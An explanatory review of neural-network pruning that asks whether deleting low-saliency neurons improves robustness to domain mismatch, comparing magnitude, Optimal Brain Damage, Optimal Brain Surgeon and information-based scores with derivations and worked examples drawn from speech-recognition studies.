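# Does removing low-saliency neurons from a trained network improve robustness to domain mismatch? What the pruning literature shows

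## Pruning, saliency and data unlike the training set

Pruning is the deletion of parts of a trained neural network. Engineers mostly prune to save memory and computing time, but since the late 1980s researchers have also hoped that removing a network's least useful parts would reduce its errors on new data. Mitra and Franco (2020), in *Investigation and Analysis of Hyper and Hypo neuron pruning*, tested this in a harder case than usual, where the new data was unlike the training data. They trained a speech recogniser on one kind of recording and tested it on another, and its error on the second kind fell when they removed some of the neurons that seemed to contribute least. It is hard to say whether to expect the same result elsewhere, partly because people who write that "pruning improves robustness" can mean different things by "pruning", "improves" and "robustness".

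### Layers, neurons and weights

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer consists of neurons (hidden units, if the layer lies between input and output). A neuron takes the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function $f$ to the sum:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

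Each neuron has its own constant $b$. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the known correct answers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so weights far outnumber neurons. Two layers of 2,048 neurons, the layer size in Mitra and Franco's recogniser, have about 4.2 million weights between them.

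Deleting a neuron removes its output and every weight into or out of it. For a neuron with 2,048-neuron layers on both sides, that is 4,096 weights. If the weights between two layers form a table with one row per receiving neuron, the deletion removes a whole row, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes it. It also removes a column of the next table. The rest of the network doesn't change, so later neurons keep weights that were trained while the deleted neuron's output was still there. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image.

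Deleting a single weight is a much smaller change than deleting a neuron. It sets one entry in the weight table to zero, and the neuron keeps its other inputs. Pruning can remove nine tenths of a layer's weights this way and leave every neuron in place. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, call the removal of whole neurons or filters structured pruning and the removal of scattered weights unstructured pruning. They distinguish the two mainly because only structured pruning makes a network faster without special hardware or software. The distinction also matters for robustness. Removing a neuron takes away everything the next layer could have learned from it, while removing weights changes the mixture that each neuron computes, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Sparsity, the share of parts removed, is also ambiguous, since 50% sparsity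 can refer to half the weights or half the neurons.

### Train, score, delete, retrain

The usual pruning procedure has changed little since Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, proposed training a network to a set level of performance, measuring the relevance of each unit and removing the least relevant. They held that spare units make learning easier and can be removed afterwards. Today an engineer trains the full or "dense" network, scores each neuron or weight, deletes the lowest-scoring ones and then retrains the rest on the original data to recover lost accuracy. The engineer may do this in one round or in many smaller ones.

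A saliency score estimates how much a part of the network contributes. The magnitude score uses the size of a neuron's weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the rise in training error that a deletion would cause, and a mutual-information score uses how much information a neuron's activity carries about its inputs or the correct label. These methods can rank the same neuron differently. Mitra and Franco ranked the neurons within each layer and called those near the bottom "hypo" neurons and those near the top "hyper" neurons. Deleting the lowest 2% of a 2,048-neuron layer removes 41 neurons.

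Retraining after pruning is optional. It often takes too much compute for models with billions of weights, and Cheng and colleagues describe a family of methods that skip it, sometimes using a correction to the surviving weights that needs little compute. If a network is both pruned and retrained, either step could account for any gain in robustness over the dense network.

Pruning methods also differ in the data they use. The magnitude score needs none, and most others need only examples from the training set, but some methods use samples from the new setting to decide what to delete. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, treat this as a separate problem, which is reasonable because these methods have information about the new setting that the others lack.

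### In-domain and out-of-domain data

In-domain data are test data that resemble the training data without repeating them. Out-of-domain data differ systematically from the training data, and this difference is called domain mismatch or distribution shift.

Mitra and Franco's in-domain test used speech from close microphones, with various microphone channels and background noises such as traffic and restaurant chatter. Their out-of-domain test used distant microphones in reverberant rooms, where echoes blur each sound into the next. Both tests contained noise, but the training set already had plenty of noise and lacked reverberation. The reverberant recordings would have been in-domain for a network trained on speech from echoing rooms. The dense network got 9.1% of words wrong in-domain, against 39.3% in simulated rooms and 42.4% in real ones.

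Current speech recognisers still have the problem seen in those of 2020. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) tested current systems on the same sentences with and without simulated room acoustics. The 15 leading systems averaged 4.4% error on close, clean speech and 41.3% in the noisiest rooms.

The standard example for images is *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each kind had five levels of severity. For a network trained on clean photographs, a clean photograph of a toucan is in-domain, while the same photograph with the grain of a picture taken in poor light is out-of-domain, although it still shows a toucan.

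Artificial changes to data are convenient because researchers can control them exactly, but a model's robustness to them may not predict its robustness to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to newly collected, unaltered photographs weakly at best.

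Much of the literature uses "robustness" in yet another sense, to mean resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to cause a mistake. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the word this way, for control systems that face such an attacker. Reverberation in a room is not chosen to cause mistakes, so a result about attackers does not settle how a pruned network will perform there.

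### Word error rate, and two ways to report a reduction

Speech researchers count mistakes with the word error rate (WER). They line up the recogniser's output with the words actually spoken, count the substituted words $S$, the missing words $D$ and the inserted words $I$, and divide by the number of words spoken, $N$:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "please send the signed contract to our office before noon" and the recogniser returns "please send a signed contract to office before the noon". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the word error rate is three errors in ten words, or 30%. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. In the noisiest rooms, Saini and colleagues measured 137% for the smallest version of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, which had transcribed stretches of noise as phrases nobody said.

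If pruning lowers the WER from 40% to 36%, the absolute reduction is 4 percentage points and the relative reduction is 4/40, or 10%. A fall from 10% to 9% is also a 10% relative reduction, but it removes 10 errors per thousand words instead of 40. Speech papers usually report the relative reduction, which sounds larger and doesn't show the starting WER, so it helps to have the absolute reduction too.

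### Three claims under one name

Invented figures make it easier to see what "pruning improves robustness" can mean. Take a dense network and three pruned versions of it:

| Network | In-domain error | Out-of-domain error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Pruned A | 10% | 36% | 26 points |
| Pruned B | 16% | 42% | 26 points |
| Pruned C | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Network A makes fewer out-of-domain errors than the dense network. Network B makes more errors than the dense network both in-domain and out-of-domain, and the gap between the two is narrower only because its in-domain errors increased more. Network C is smaller than the dense network and no worse. Authors have reasons to call each of these an improvement, but only A gives better results to a user in the reverberant room.

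In real data, too, the classifier with lower error is not always the one that loses less accuracy under a shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one classifier whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, although the second is more accurate on both tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern when they compared AlexNet, an early image network, with the later ResNet family. The ResNets made fewer errors on damaged photographs, but the damage increased their error by nearly as much as it had AlexNet's, and perhaps by more on the paper's measure.

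Taori and colleagues measure robustness in two ways. Relative robustness is the change in a network's accuracy on shifted data after it is modified. Effective robustness is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary data, given the trend across standard networks. A modification can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on shifted data. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness, calculated for one common architecture, was minus 8.5 points.

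Pruning studies differ in which of these they measure. *Models Out of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compares networks with deleted weights against the trend, and notes from earlier work that pruning can help or hurt performance on corrupted images, depending on the architecture and the pruning method. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) measures "prune potential", roughly how much of a network one can remove before its error rises noticeably, which concerns networks like C.

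Deletion helps under domain mismatch if network A's out-of-domain error is lower than the dense network's, which Taori and colleagues call positive relative robustness. A narrower gap between in-domain and out-of-domain error, or an unchanged out-of-domain error, may be useful, but neither shows that deletion helps.

### Why deletion might help, and why it might not

The old argument that pruning improves robustness is based on overfitting. A network with more weights than its task requires can use the extra weights to fit accidents of the training set, such as a wrong label or the hum of a particular microphone. These accidents do not recur in new data, so fitting them causes errors there. Without the extra weights, the network has to rely on patterns that hold more widely.

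Early pruning researchers more or less took it for granted that pruning improves generalisation. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, listed better generalisation first among the expected benefits of removing unimportant weights, and Hassibi and Stork gave it as a purpose of Optimal Brain Surgeon. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation* made the same case for removing hidden units, since this leaves fewer parameters to fit the data. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues stated the general principle that, of two models that do equally well on the observed data, the one with fewer parameters should do better on the test data.

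Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones, which contradicts that principle. They also found that retraining on the same schedule without deleting anything often gave as large a gain as pruning. Their heavily pruned networks did fit deliberately mislabelled examples less closely, which gives the principle some support. All of these findings concern new data that resembles the training data.

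Getting from there to unfamiliar data takes a further step. Mitra and Franco take it by supposing that an overfitted network has learned fine detail of its training recordings which other recordings do not share. Sazdar and colleagues have a modern version, in which surplus capacity memorises features peculiar to the training domains. They add a complication, though: a large weight may encode exactly such a feature. If so, a method that deletes small weights and keeps large ones could leave the harmful part in place. (Their own method deletes single weights on which different training domains pull in opposite directions, which is a different thing from deleting low-saliency neurons.)

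If a network relied heavily on a chance pattern in its training set, deleting the neuron responsible would raise the training error, and a saliency score that estimates this rise would rank the neuron high. The lowest-ranked neurons have little effect, good or bad, on how the network performs on the training data. The overfitting argument is about surplus capacity in general, so it does not by itself explain why these neurons should be the right ones to remove.

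The same fact also supports an objection to pruning, because a neuron that is idle on the training data may matter on other data. For example, a neuron that responds to the fading tail of an echo would rarely be active on close-microphone speech, so a saliency score computed from that speech could rank it near the bottom even if it were useful in a reverberant room. In-domain tests would not reveal the loss. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) reports this pattern in language models. On a fact-checking task, a model with 60% of its weights removed kept its in-domain accuracy, but its out-of-domain accuracy fell substantially. Saini and colleagues saw something similar in compressed speech recognisers, which matched the others on clean speech and fell furthest behind in noisy rooms, although those systems were compressed by methods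 other than pruning.

Training shapes a neuron only through examples that affect its output, so a neuron that stayed idle throughout training has had little chance to learn anything useful about echoes. The objection is more serious for neurons that serve rare cases, because a handful of echoing recordings in a large training set might be enough to shape a neuron but too few to raise its saliency score. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) offers some evidence against the objection. Its partly pruned models did better than the dense model on altered text, and the paper suggests that the dense model had overfitted to the names and contexts typical of its training data. However, when the embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers) were pruned as well, the advantage on altered text disappeared, even though results on the ordinary test didn't change.

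Both arguments therefore depend on what a low-saliency neuron does on data unlike the training set. It might add useful information or noise, and because it does very little on the training set, its behaviour there is poor evidence for either.

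## How magnitude, Optimal Brain Surgeon and mutual-information scores rank neurons

The most direct way to rank a layer's neurons is to delete each one in turn, measure how much the training error changes, and restore it before deleting the next. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) calls this the oracle. It takes one pass over the data for every neuron, and the ranking is out of date once any neuron is permanently removed. Finding the best set of neurons to delete is even harder. VGG-16, a widely used image network, has 4,224 convolutional filters, so there are $2^{4224}$ possible sets. Most saliency scores are substitutes for the oracle that need less computation.

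### The size of the weights

For a neuron with incoming weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, a common magnitude score is the mean square:

$$S_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2$$

Mitra and Franco used the "power" of a neuron's weights, which in signal processing usually means a sum or mean of squares. The two give the same ranking within a fully connected layer, because all its neurons have the same number of incoming weights.

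The score can be computed from the trained weights alone, without data. Using it assumes that small weights have small effects, but a weight's effect also depends on the size of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is typically 20 contributes 2 to the neuron's sum, more than the 0.5 contributed by a weight of 1.0 on an input of 0.5. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Many networks use neurons that pass positive sums on unchanged and turn negative sums into zero. Dividing such a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output exactly the same but reduces the neuron's magnitude score to a hundredth of its original value.

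### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error $E$ when the weight is deleted. To avoid testing every deletion, they approximated $E$ near the trained weights. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta w_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

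Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives $H_{ij}$. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$, the curvature, measures how sharply the error rises as weight $i$ moves away from its best value. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much changing weight $i$ alters the effect of changing weight $j$.

Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifications. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the error, where all the slopes are zero, and they dropped the higher-order terms. They also ignored the off-diagonal entries. Deleting weight $q$ means setting $\delta w_q = -w_q$, which leaves

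$$S_q = \tfrac{1}{2}H_{qq}\,w_q^2$$

This is a magnitude score multiplied by a curvature. The curvature is easiest to interpret for a single neuron that outputs its weighted sum directly and is trained on half the mean squared error, where $H_{ij}$ is the average of $x_i x_j$ over the training examples. A weight on a strong input has high curvature, so the score accounts for input size, which weight magnitude alone does not. Two inputs that tend to rise and fall together have a large off-diagonal entry.

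Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian makes no difference when one weight is removed and the others stay fixed, because each cross term multiplies the changes in two different weights. It matters when many weights are removed at once. On a digit-recognition network with about 2,600 adjustable parameters, the summed saliencies matched the actual rise in error until about 30% of the parameters had been removed, and then the two diverged. The simplification made the method practical, because the full Hessian of that network has about 6.5 million entries, while computing its diagonal takes roughly as much work as computing the ordinary training gradient.

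The assumption that training has reached a minimum is also doubtful in practice. Engineers often stop training early, when the error on held-out data stops falling, to limit overfitting. *Early Brain Damage* (Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann, 1996) showed that Optimal Brain Damage then misestimates how much a deletion changes the error, because the slopes it ignores are not zero. Mitra and Franco also stopped training early, and their OBS scores rest on the same assumption, so the scores may contain a similar error.

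### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Damage estimates the cost of a deletion with the other weights held still. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, asked instead what a deletion costs if the other weights move to make up for it. They kept the whole Hessian and looked for the change $\delta w$ that raises the error least while bringing weight $q$ to zero:

$$\min_{\delta w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{T} H\,\delta w \quad\text{subject to}\quad e_q^{T}\delta w + w_q = 0$$

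The vector $e_q$ has a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The standard method for such a problem adds the constraint to the quantity being minimised, with an unknown multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{T} H\,\delta w + \lambda\,(e_q^{T}\delta w + w_q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta w$ to zero gives $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the $q$-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The compensating update and the resulting rise in error are therefore

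$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

OBS deletes the weight with the smallest $L_q$, applies the update, recomputes the inverse Hessian and repeats.

The Optimal Brain Damage and magnitude scores are special cases of the Optimal Brain Surgeon score. If the Hessian is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ equals $1/H_{qq}$ and $L_q$ becomes the Optimal Brain Damage score. If the diagonal entries are also equal, the ranking depends only on $w_q^2$, so it matches the ranking by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined.

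The smallest test in the Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) paper used a nine-weight network trained on "exclusive or", which outputs one when exactly one of its two inputs is one. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and OBS each selected a different weight to delete. After either of the first two deletions, even retraining could not restore zero error. OBS adjusted the remaining weights as part of the deletion, and the error was zero without retraining. When the test was repeated from other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes selected a suitable weight, but only OBS did so every time. The training set covered every possible input, so the test did not measure how the deletions affected performance on new data.

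Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) computes the inverse Hessian in a single pass through the training examples. The Hessian is the average, over those examples, of the products of each example's derivatives, so both the ranking and the compensating update depend on which weights acted together on the training data.

### A three-weight example

An invented example shows why that could matter under domain mismatch. It is an illustration and not evidence about real networks. Suppose a trained model has weights $(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.5)$ and the Hessian

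$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the simple neuron above, this means that the first two inputs are nearly interchangeable in the training data and the third is unrelated to them. The scores are:

| Weight | Value | Optimal Brain Damage cost | OBS cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.061 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

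The magnitude score and Optimal Brain Damage both delete the third weight, which increases the error by 0.125. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the second weight and raises the first from 1.0 to 1.72, which increases the error by only 0.061. The larger first weight compensates for the deleted one because the first two inputs usually move together.

Now suppose that the correlation of 0.9 vanishes in a new domain, while the best weights are still $(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.5)$. Deleting the third weight still raises the loss by 0.125, but the OBS deletion now raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.72^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.579$, more than four times as much. Of that, 0.320 comes from the missing weight and 0.259 from the compensation, which now adds error instead of reducing it. The OBS deletion raises the loss less than deleting the third weight only while the correlation stays above about 0.79.

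Retraining on the original data has the same weakness. With the second weight fixed at zero, gradient descent on this error would also move the first weight to 1.72. Whichever score is used to choose what to delete, a network that is pruned and then retrained can thus become more dependent on correlations in its training set that may not hold in the new domain. If they do hold, the compensation helps.

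### From weights to whole neurons

Optimal Brain Damage and OBS, as first published, score single weights. Scoring a neuron requires combining the scores of its weights, and the obvious methods give different results. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) compared two methods using a simpler score, which estimates the effect of deleting a weight as its value times the slope of the error, $g_i w_i$. The first method adds these estimates over a neuron's weights and squares the total, while the second squares each estimate and then adds. If two weights have estimates of $+3$ and $-3$, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 18. The first more directly estimates the effect of deleting both weights together, but for neurons with many weights it correlated very poorly with the measured effect, so Molchanov and colleagues usually added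 the squares.

Off-diagonal Hessian entries create a similar problem for the second-order scores. If the first two weights in the example belong to one neuron, their Optimal Brain Damage scores add up to 0.82. Deleting both raises the loss by 1.54, because their effects partly overlap and neither remains to compensate for the other's removal.

Stahlberger and Riedmiller, in *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, solved the OBS problem for a whole group of weights. They chose the group to be all the outgoing weights of one neuron, since a neuron without outgoing weights cannot affect the output. Let $M$ be a matrix with one column $e_q$ for each of those weights. Then the cost of deleting the neuron and the update to the remaining weights are

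$$\Delta E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{T}M\,(M^{T}H^{-1}M)^{-1}M^{T}w, \qquad \Delta w = -H^{-1}M\,(M^{T}H^{-1}M)^{-1}M^{T}w$$

When a neuron has only one outgoing weight, both formulas reduce to ordinary OBS. On a small medical classification network, pruning whole neurons took 76 minutes of computing time, compared with 511 minutes for pruning weight by weight.

Neither version is practical without shortcuts for layers as large as Mitra and Franco's. The Hessian for the 4.2 million weights between two layers of 2,048 neurons would have more than 17 trillion entries. Mitra and Franco report using OBS to rank the neurons in each layer, but they don't explain how they approximated the Hessian or combined scores for weights into scores for neurons, and they don't mention the compensating update. If they left it out, their OBS results show only the effect of deletion, and the risk in the three-weight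 example does not apply to them.

### Mutual information

Information scores ignore the weights and look at how a neuron's output behaves. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a neuron's activity $A$ and the correct label $Y$ it is

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

The result, in bits, is zero if the activity and the label are independent, and one if the activity determines which of two equally likely labels applies. The information between the activity and the inputs, $I(A;X)$, uses the same formula with $X$ in place of the label.

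Take three invented neurons that are each either on or off, in a network that has to tell vowels from consonants, with equal numbers of both:

| Neuron | On for vowels | On for consonants | Information about the label | Information about the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits | 1.00 bit |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |
| C | 2% | 0% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

A neuron's output is determined by its inputs, so its information about them equals the uncertainty in the output, which is one bit for a neuron that is on half the time. Neuron B might be responding to the speaker's sex or to a passing car. It ranks last by information about the label and joint first by information about the inputs, so a method described as "pruning by mutual information" could delete B or keep it, depending on which of the two it uses. Neuron C is perfectly reliable when it fires, because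 it never fires on a consonant, but it fires so rarely that it ranks low in both columns.

The label version needs labelled examples, and both versions need enough data to estimate probabilities. Real neurons have continuous outputs, which usually have to be sorted into bins, and the result depends on the bins chosen. In *Large Language Model Pruning*, Huang, Song and Pao (2024) say that estimates for large networks are unreliable partly because of the choice of bin width and the number of samples required. Their estimator avoids bins, but its accuracy still depends on a width setting.

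Huang and colleagues also distinguish relevance, the information a neuron carries about the label, from redundancy, the information it shares with other neurons. If neuron A had an exact duplicate, both copies would score high on relevance, yet the network could lose either one, though not both, without losing any information. Their method measures redundancy, so it needs no labels, and it deletes neurons whose information is also carried by others in the layer.

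The idea of ranking neurons by information is old. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation* applied it to hidden units decades before language models. A recent version comes from Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, who score the whole set of neurons that will remain instead of scoring neurons one by one. They reduce each neuron's output to its sign and count how often each pattern $\phi$ of signs across the layer occurs. Keeping only some neurons makes certain patterns look alike. The score, which they call mapping entropy, measures what this loses:

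$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the real frequency of a pattern, and $\bar p(\phi)$ is the frequency estimated from the remaining neurons by spreading the probability evenly over all the patterns those neurons can no longer distinguish. A lower score means a smaller loss. The method uses no labels.

Mele and colleagues first tried it on networks built with groups of identical hidden neurons, where it kept one neuron from each group. On an artificial classification task, the 30 hidden neurons split into two types, either of which was enough to tell the classes apart. Late in training, the lowest-scoring sets of ten or more neurons consisted almost entirely of one type. The neurons left out of those sets could still do the task, so a low rank did not mean that a neuron had learned nothing useful.

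### Mitra and Franco's cross-correlation score

The score that Mitra and Franco call MI, and credit with the lowest out-of-domain word error rate in two of the three layers, is not mutual information in the strict sense. It contains no probabilities. Write $y(t)$ for the neuron's output at time $t$, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the outputs of the $N$ neurons in the preceding layer, and $W_t$ for a window of moments around $t$. The score is then

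$$r(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Bigl|\sum_{s\in W_t} y(t)\,x_i(s)\Bigr|$$

One way to score a neuron is to multiply its output by each input at each moment in the window, sum the products for each input, take the absolute value of each sum and average over the inputs. The calculation uses a subset of the training data and no labels. Mitra and Franco interpret a low score as a sign that the neuron's output is unrelated to its inputs and passes little information to the next layer.

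An ordinary correlation subtracts each quantity's average and divides by its spread, so it measures whether two quantities vary together regardless of their size. This score omits both steps, so a neuron with larger outputs gets a higher score even if those outputs never vary.

The formula also simplifies. The neuron's own output $y(t)$ is the same in every term of both sums, so it can come out in front:

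$$r(t) = \bigl|y(t)\bigr| \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Bigl|\sum_{s\in W_t} x_i(s)\Bigr|$$

The second factor depends only on the preceding layer, so at any moment it is the same for every neuron in the layer being ranked. As printed, the score therefore ranks neurons at each moment by the size of their output. Averaging the score over a set of recordings gives each neuron's mean activity, weighted toward moments when the preceding layer is more active.

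Suppose a layer has two inputs whose outputs over the window sum to 2.0 and 1.0, so that the second factor is 1.5. A neuron with an output of 0.9 scores 1.35, and one with an output of 0.1 scores 0.15. If the first neuron always outputs 0.9, whatever the speaker says, it still scores 1.35, although its mutual information with any variable is zero.

This fits the names Mitra and Franco gave their groups, since they describe hypo neurons as barely active and hyper neurons as mostly active. It fits less well with their explanation that the score did well because it uses the correlation of speech sounds over time. The time window in the printed formula changes how much each moment counts but cannot favour one neuron over another at that moment. Their program may have differed from the formula. If it summed the products over many values of $t$ before taking the absolute value, the simplification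 would not hold, and the score would depend partly on how inputs and outputs vary together. Otherwise, their experiment compares ranking neurons by weight size, by estimated effect on the error, and by activity.

Measuring activity makes some sense, because a neuron whose output is always near zero adds almost nothing to the next layer, and deleting it changes little on the same kind of data. A neuron stuck at 0.9 carries no information, but deleting it still shifts the sum in every neuron it feeds. Mele and colleagues had a related problem on their artificial task. After deleting neurons, they had to refit the constant in the output neuron, because otherwise almost every reduced network would have had an accuracy near 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

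### Predicting the effect of a deletion

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues tested several scores against an oracle ranking, which they made by removing each filter of a trained image network in turn and recording the absolute change in training error. They compared each score's ranking with the oracle's using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the correlations within layers for two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Both were pretrained on ImageNet, and for the first four columns Molchanov and colleagues trained them further on small collections of bird or flower photographs.

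| Score | VGG-16, birds | VGG-16, flowers | AlexNet, birds | AlexNet, flowers | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.28 | – | – | – | – |
| Mean activity | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Slope times activity | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

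The last row shows the score that Molchanov and colleagues proposed, which multiplies a filter's output by the slope of the error with respect to that output. It was at least as good as the others in every column. Mutual information did little better than weight magnitude, although it improved near the output, where it reached 0.61 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer against 0.21 for weight magnitude. Weight magnitude and mean activity, the two scores closest to what Mitra and Franco's formulas describe, differ widely, and which one does better depends on the column.

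Weight magnitude did as well as Optimal Brain Damage on ImageNet and much worse in three of the other four columns. One possible reason is that the weights still largely reflected the original ImageNet training, while the oracle measured error on birds or flowers. If so, a filter's weight size would be a guide to its importance on the original dataset but a poor one under domain mismatch. Dataset size and the amount of training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

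In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues reported that a refined version of the slope-based score had a rank correlation above 0.93 with the measured effect of deletion in large ImageNet networks. Estimating how deleting one filter immediately affects performance on familiar data is thus close to a solved problem. None of these tests included Optimal Brain Surgeon.

Even a ranking that perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single neuron can fail when many are removed. In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) switched off each neuron of small digit-recognition networks separately, ranked the neurons by the measured change in error, and then deleted them in that order without retraining. The error began to rise at once. When they remeasured the remaining neurons after each deletion, they could remove nearly 60% of the neurons in a one-layer network, and 40%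 in a two-layer one, with little loss.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues used a second-order estimate of each neuron's effect to prune a network that had learned the cosine function. The error rose sharply over the first few deletions and fell back to zero after the sixth. They concluded that those neurons had been cancelling one another out, so deleting them did harm only while some of the group remained.

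Mitra and Franco sorted each layer's neurons by saliency and deleted between 2% and 12% of them. They don't describe recalculating saliency between deletions. This probably matters little at 2%, but at 12% the deleted neurons may include some that became more important as others were removed.

Molchanov and colleagues found a related problem in 2016 when they used an oracle to measure how deleting each filter changed the training error. Deleting some filters lowered the error, but deleting those filters first gave worse training accuracy than starting with the filters that changed the error least in either direction, because the large individual effects did not add up as predicted.

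Retraining further weakens the link between score and outcome. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the scores of the deleted parts with the network's test accuracy after retraining. The rank correlation was −0.006 for magnitude and 0.046 for a slope-based score. Neither is distinguishable from zero, although the paper treats the sign of the first as support for magnitude pruning. In *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression*, Baktash, Natale and Viennot (2019) deleted single weights from small digit-recognition networks and retrained between rounds. Optimal Brain Damage has a better theory of the immediate damage, but magnitude did at least as well, and consistently better once very few weights remained.

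The amount of pruning also affects how much the choice of score matters. In an artificial task used by Mele and colleagues, sets of neurons chosen by mapping entropy usually beat random sets when the network kept up to 18 of its 30 neurons, but the two were nearly indistinguishable when it kept 22. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered in small language models but hardly at all in large ones, where many neurons have close substitutes. Both results suggest that the three rankings could produce similar networks after light pruning of a wide layer, even if they select different neurons.

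### Saliency belongs to the training domain

None of the three scores in Mitra and Franco's comparison uses out-of-domain data. Even the magnitude score depends on the training domain, because the weights come from training on that domain's data.

Suppose a neuron responds to echoes and so rarely fires on close-microphone speech. Its output is 1 on one training frame in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and it feeds a simple output neuron through a weight of 1.0. The curvature for that weight is the mean square of the neuron's output, 0.001, so the Optimal Brain Damage cost is 0.0005. The OBS cost can only be the same or lower. The neuron's mean activity is 0.001, and its information about its inputs is about 0.01 bits. All these measures would rank it near the bottom. Magnitude pruning might happen to keep it, since a weight of 1.0 is not small.

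Suppose reverberation makes the same neuron fire on 300 frames in a thousand. If 1.0 is still the right weight, deleting the neuron raises the error by 0.15, which is 300 times the estimate. If the right weight is now zero, because the neuron is responding to echoes as though they were speech, deleting it lowers the error by 0.15. The neuron's scores on close-microphone recordings are the same in both cases.

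## Early tests of whether pruned networks generalise better

Only a test on data unlike the training set can tell those two cases apart, and early pruning researchers seldom ran one. Between about 1989 and 2000, they promised better generalisation but mostly measured it on held-out examples from the same source as the training set. Their largest network had only about 100,000 weights, so their numbers are not a reliable guide to pruning a modern speech recogniser. Their disagreements are more relevant today, and in 1991 Sietsma and Dow asked almost the same question that Mitra and Franco took up three decades later.

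### The Optimal Brain papers

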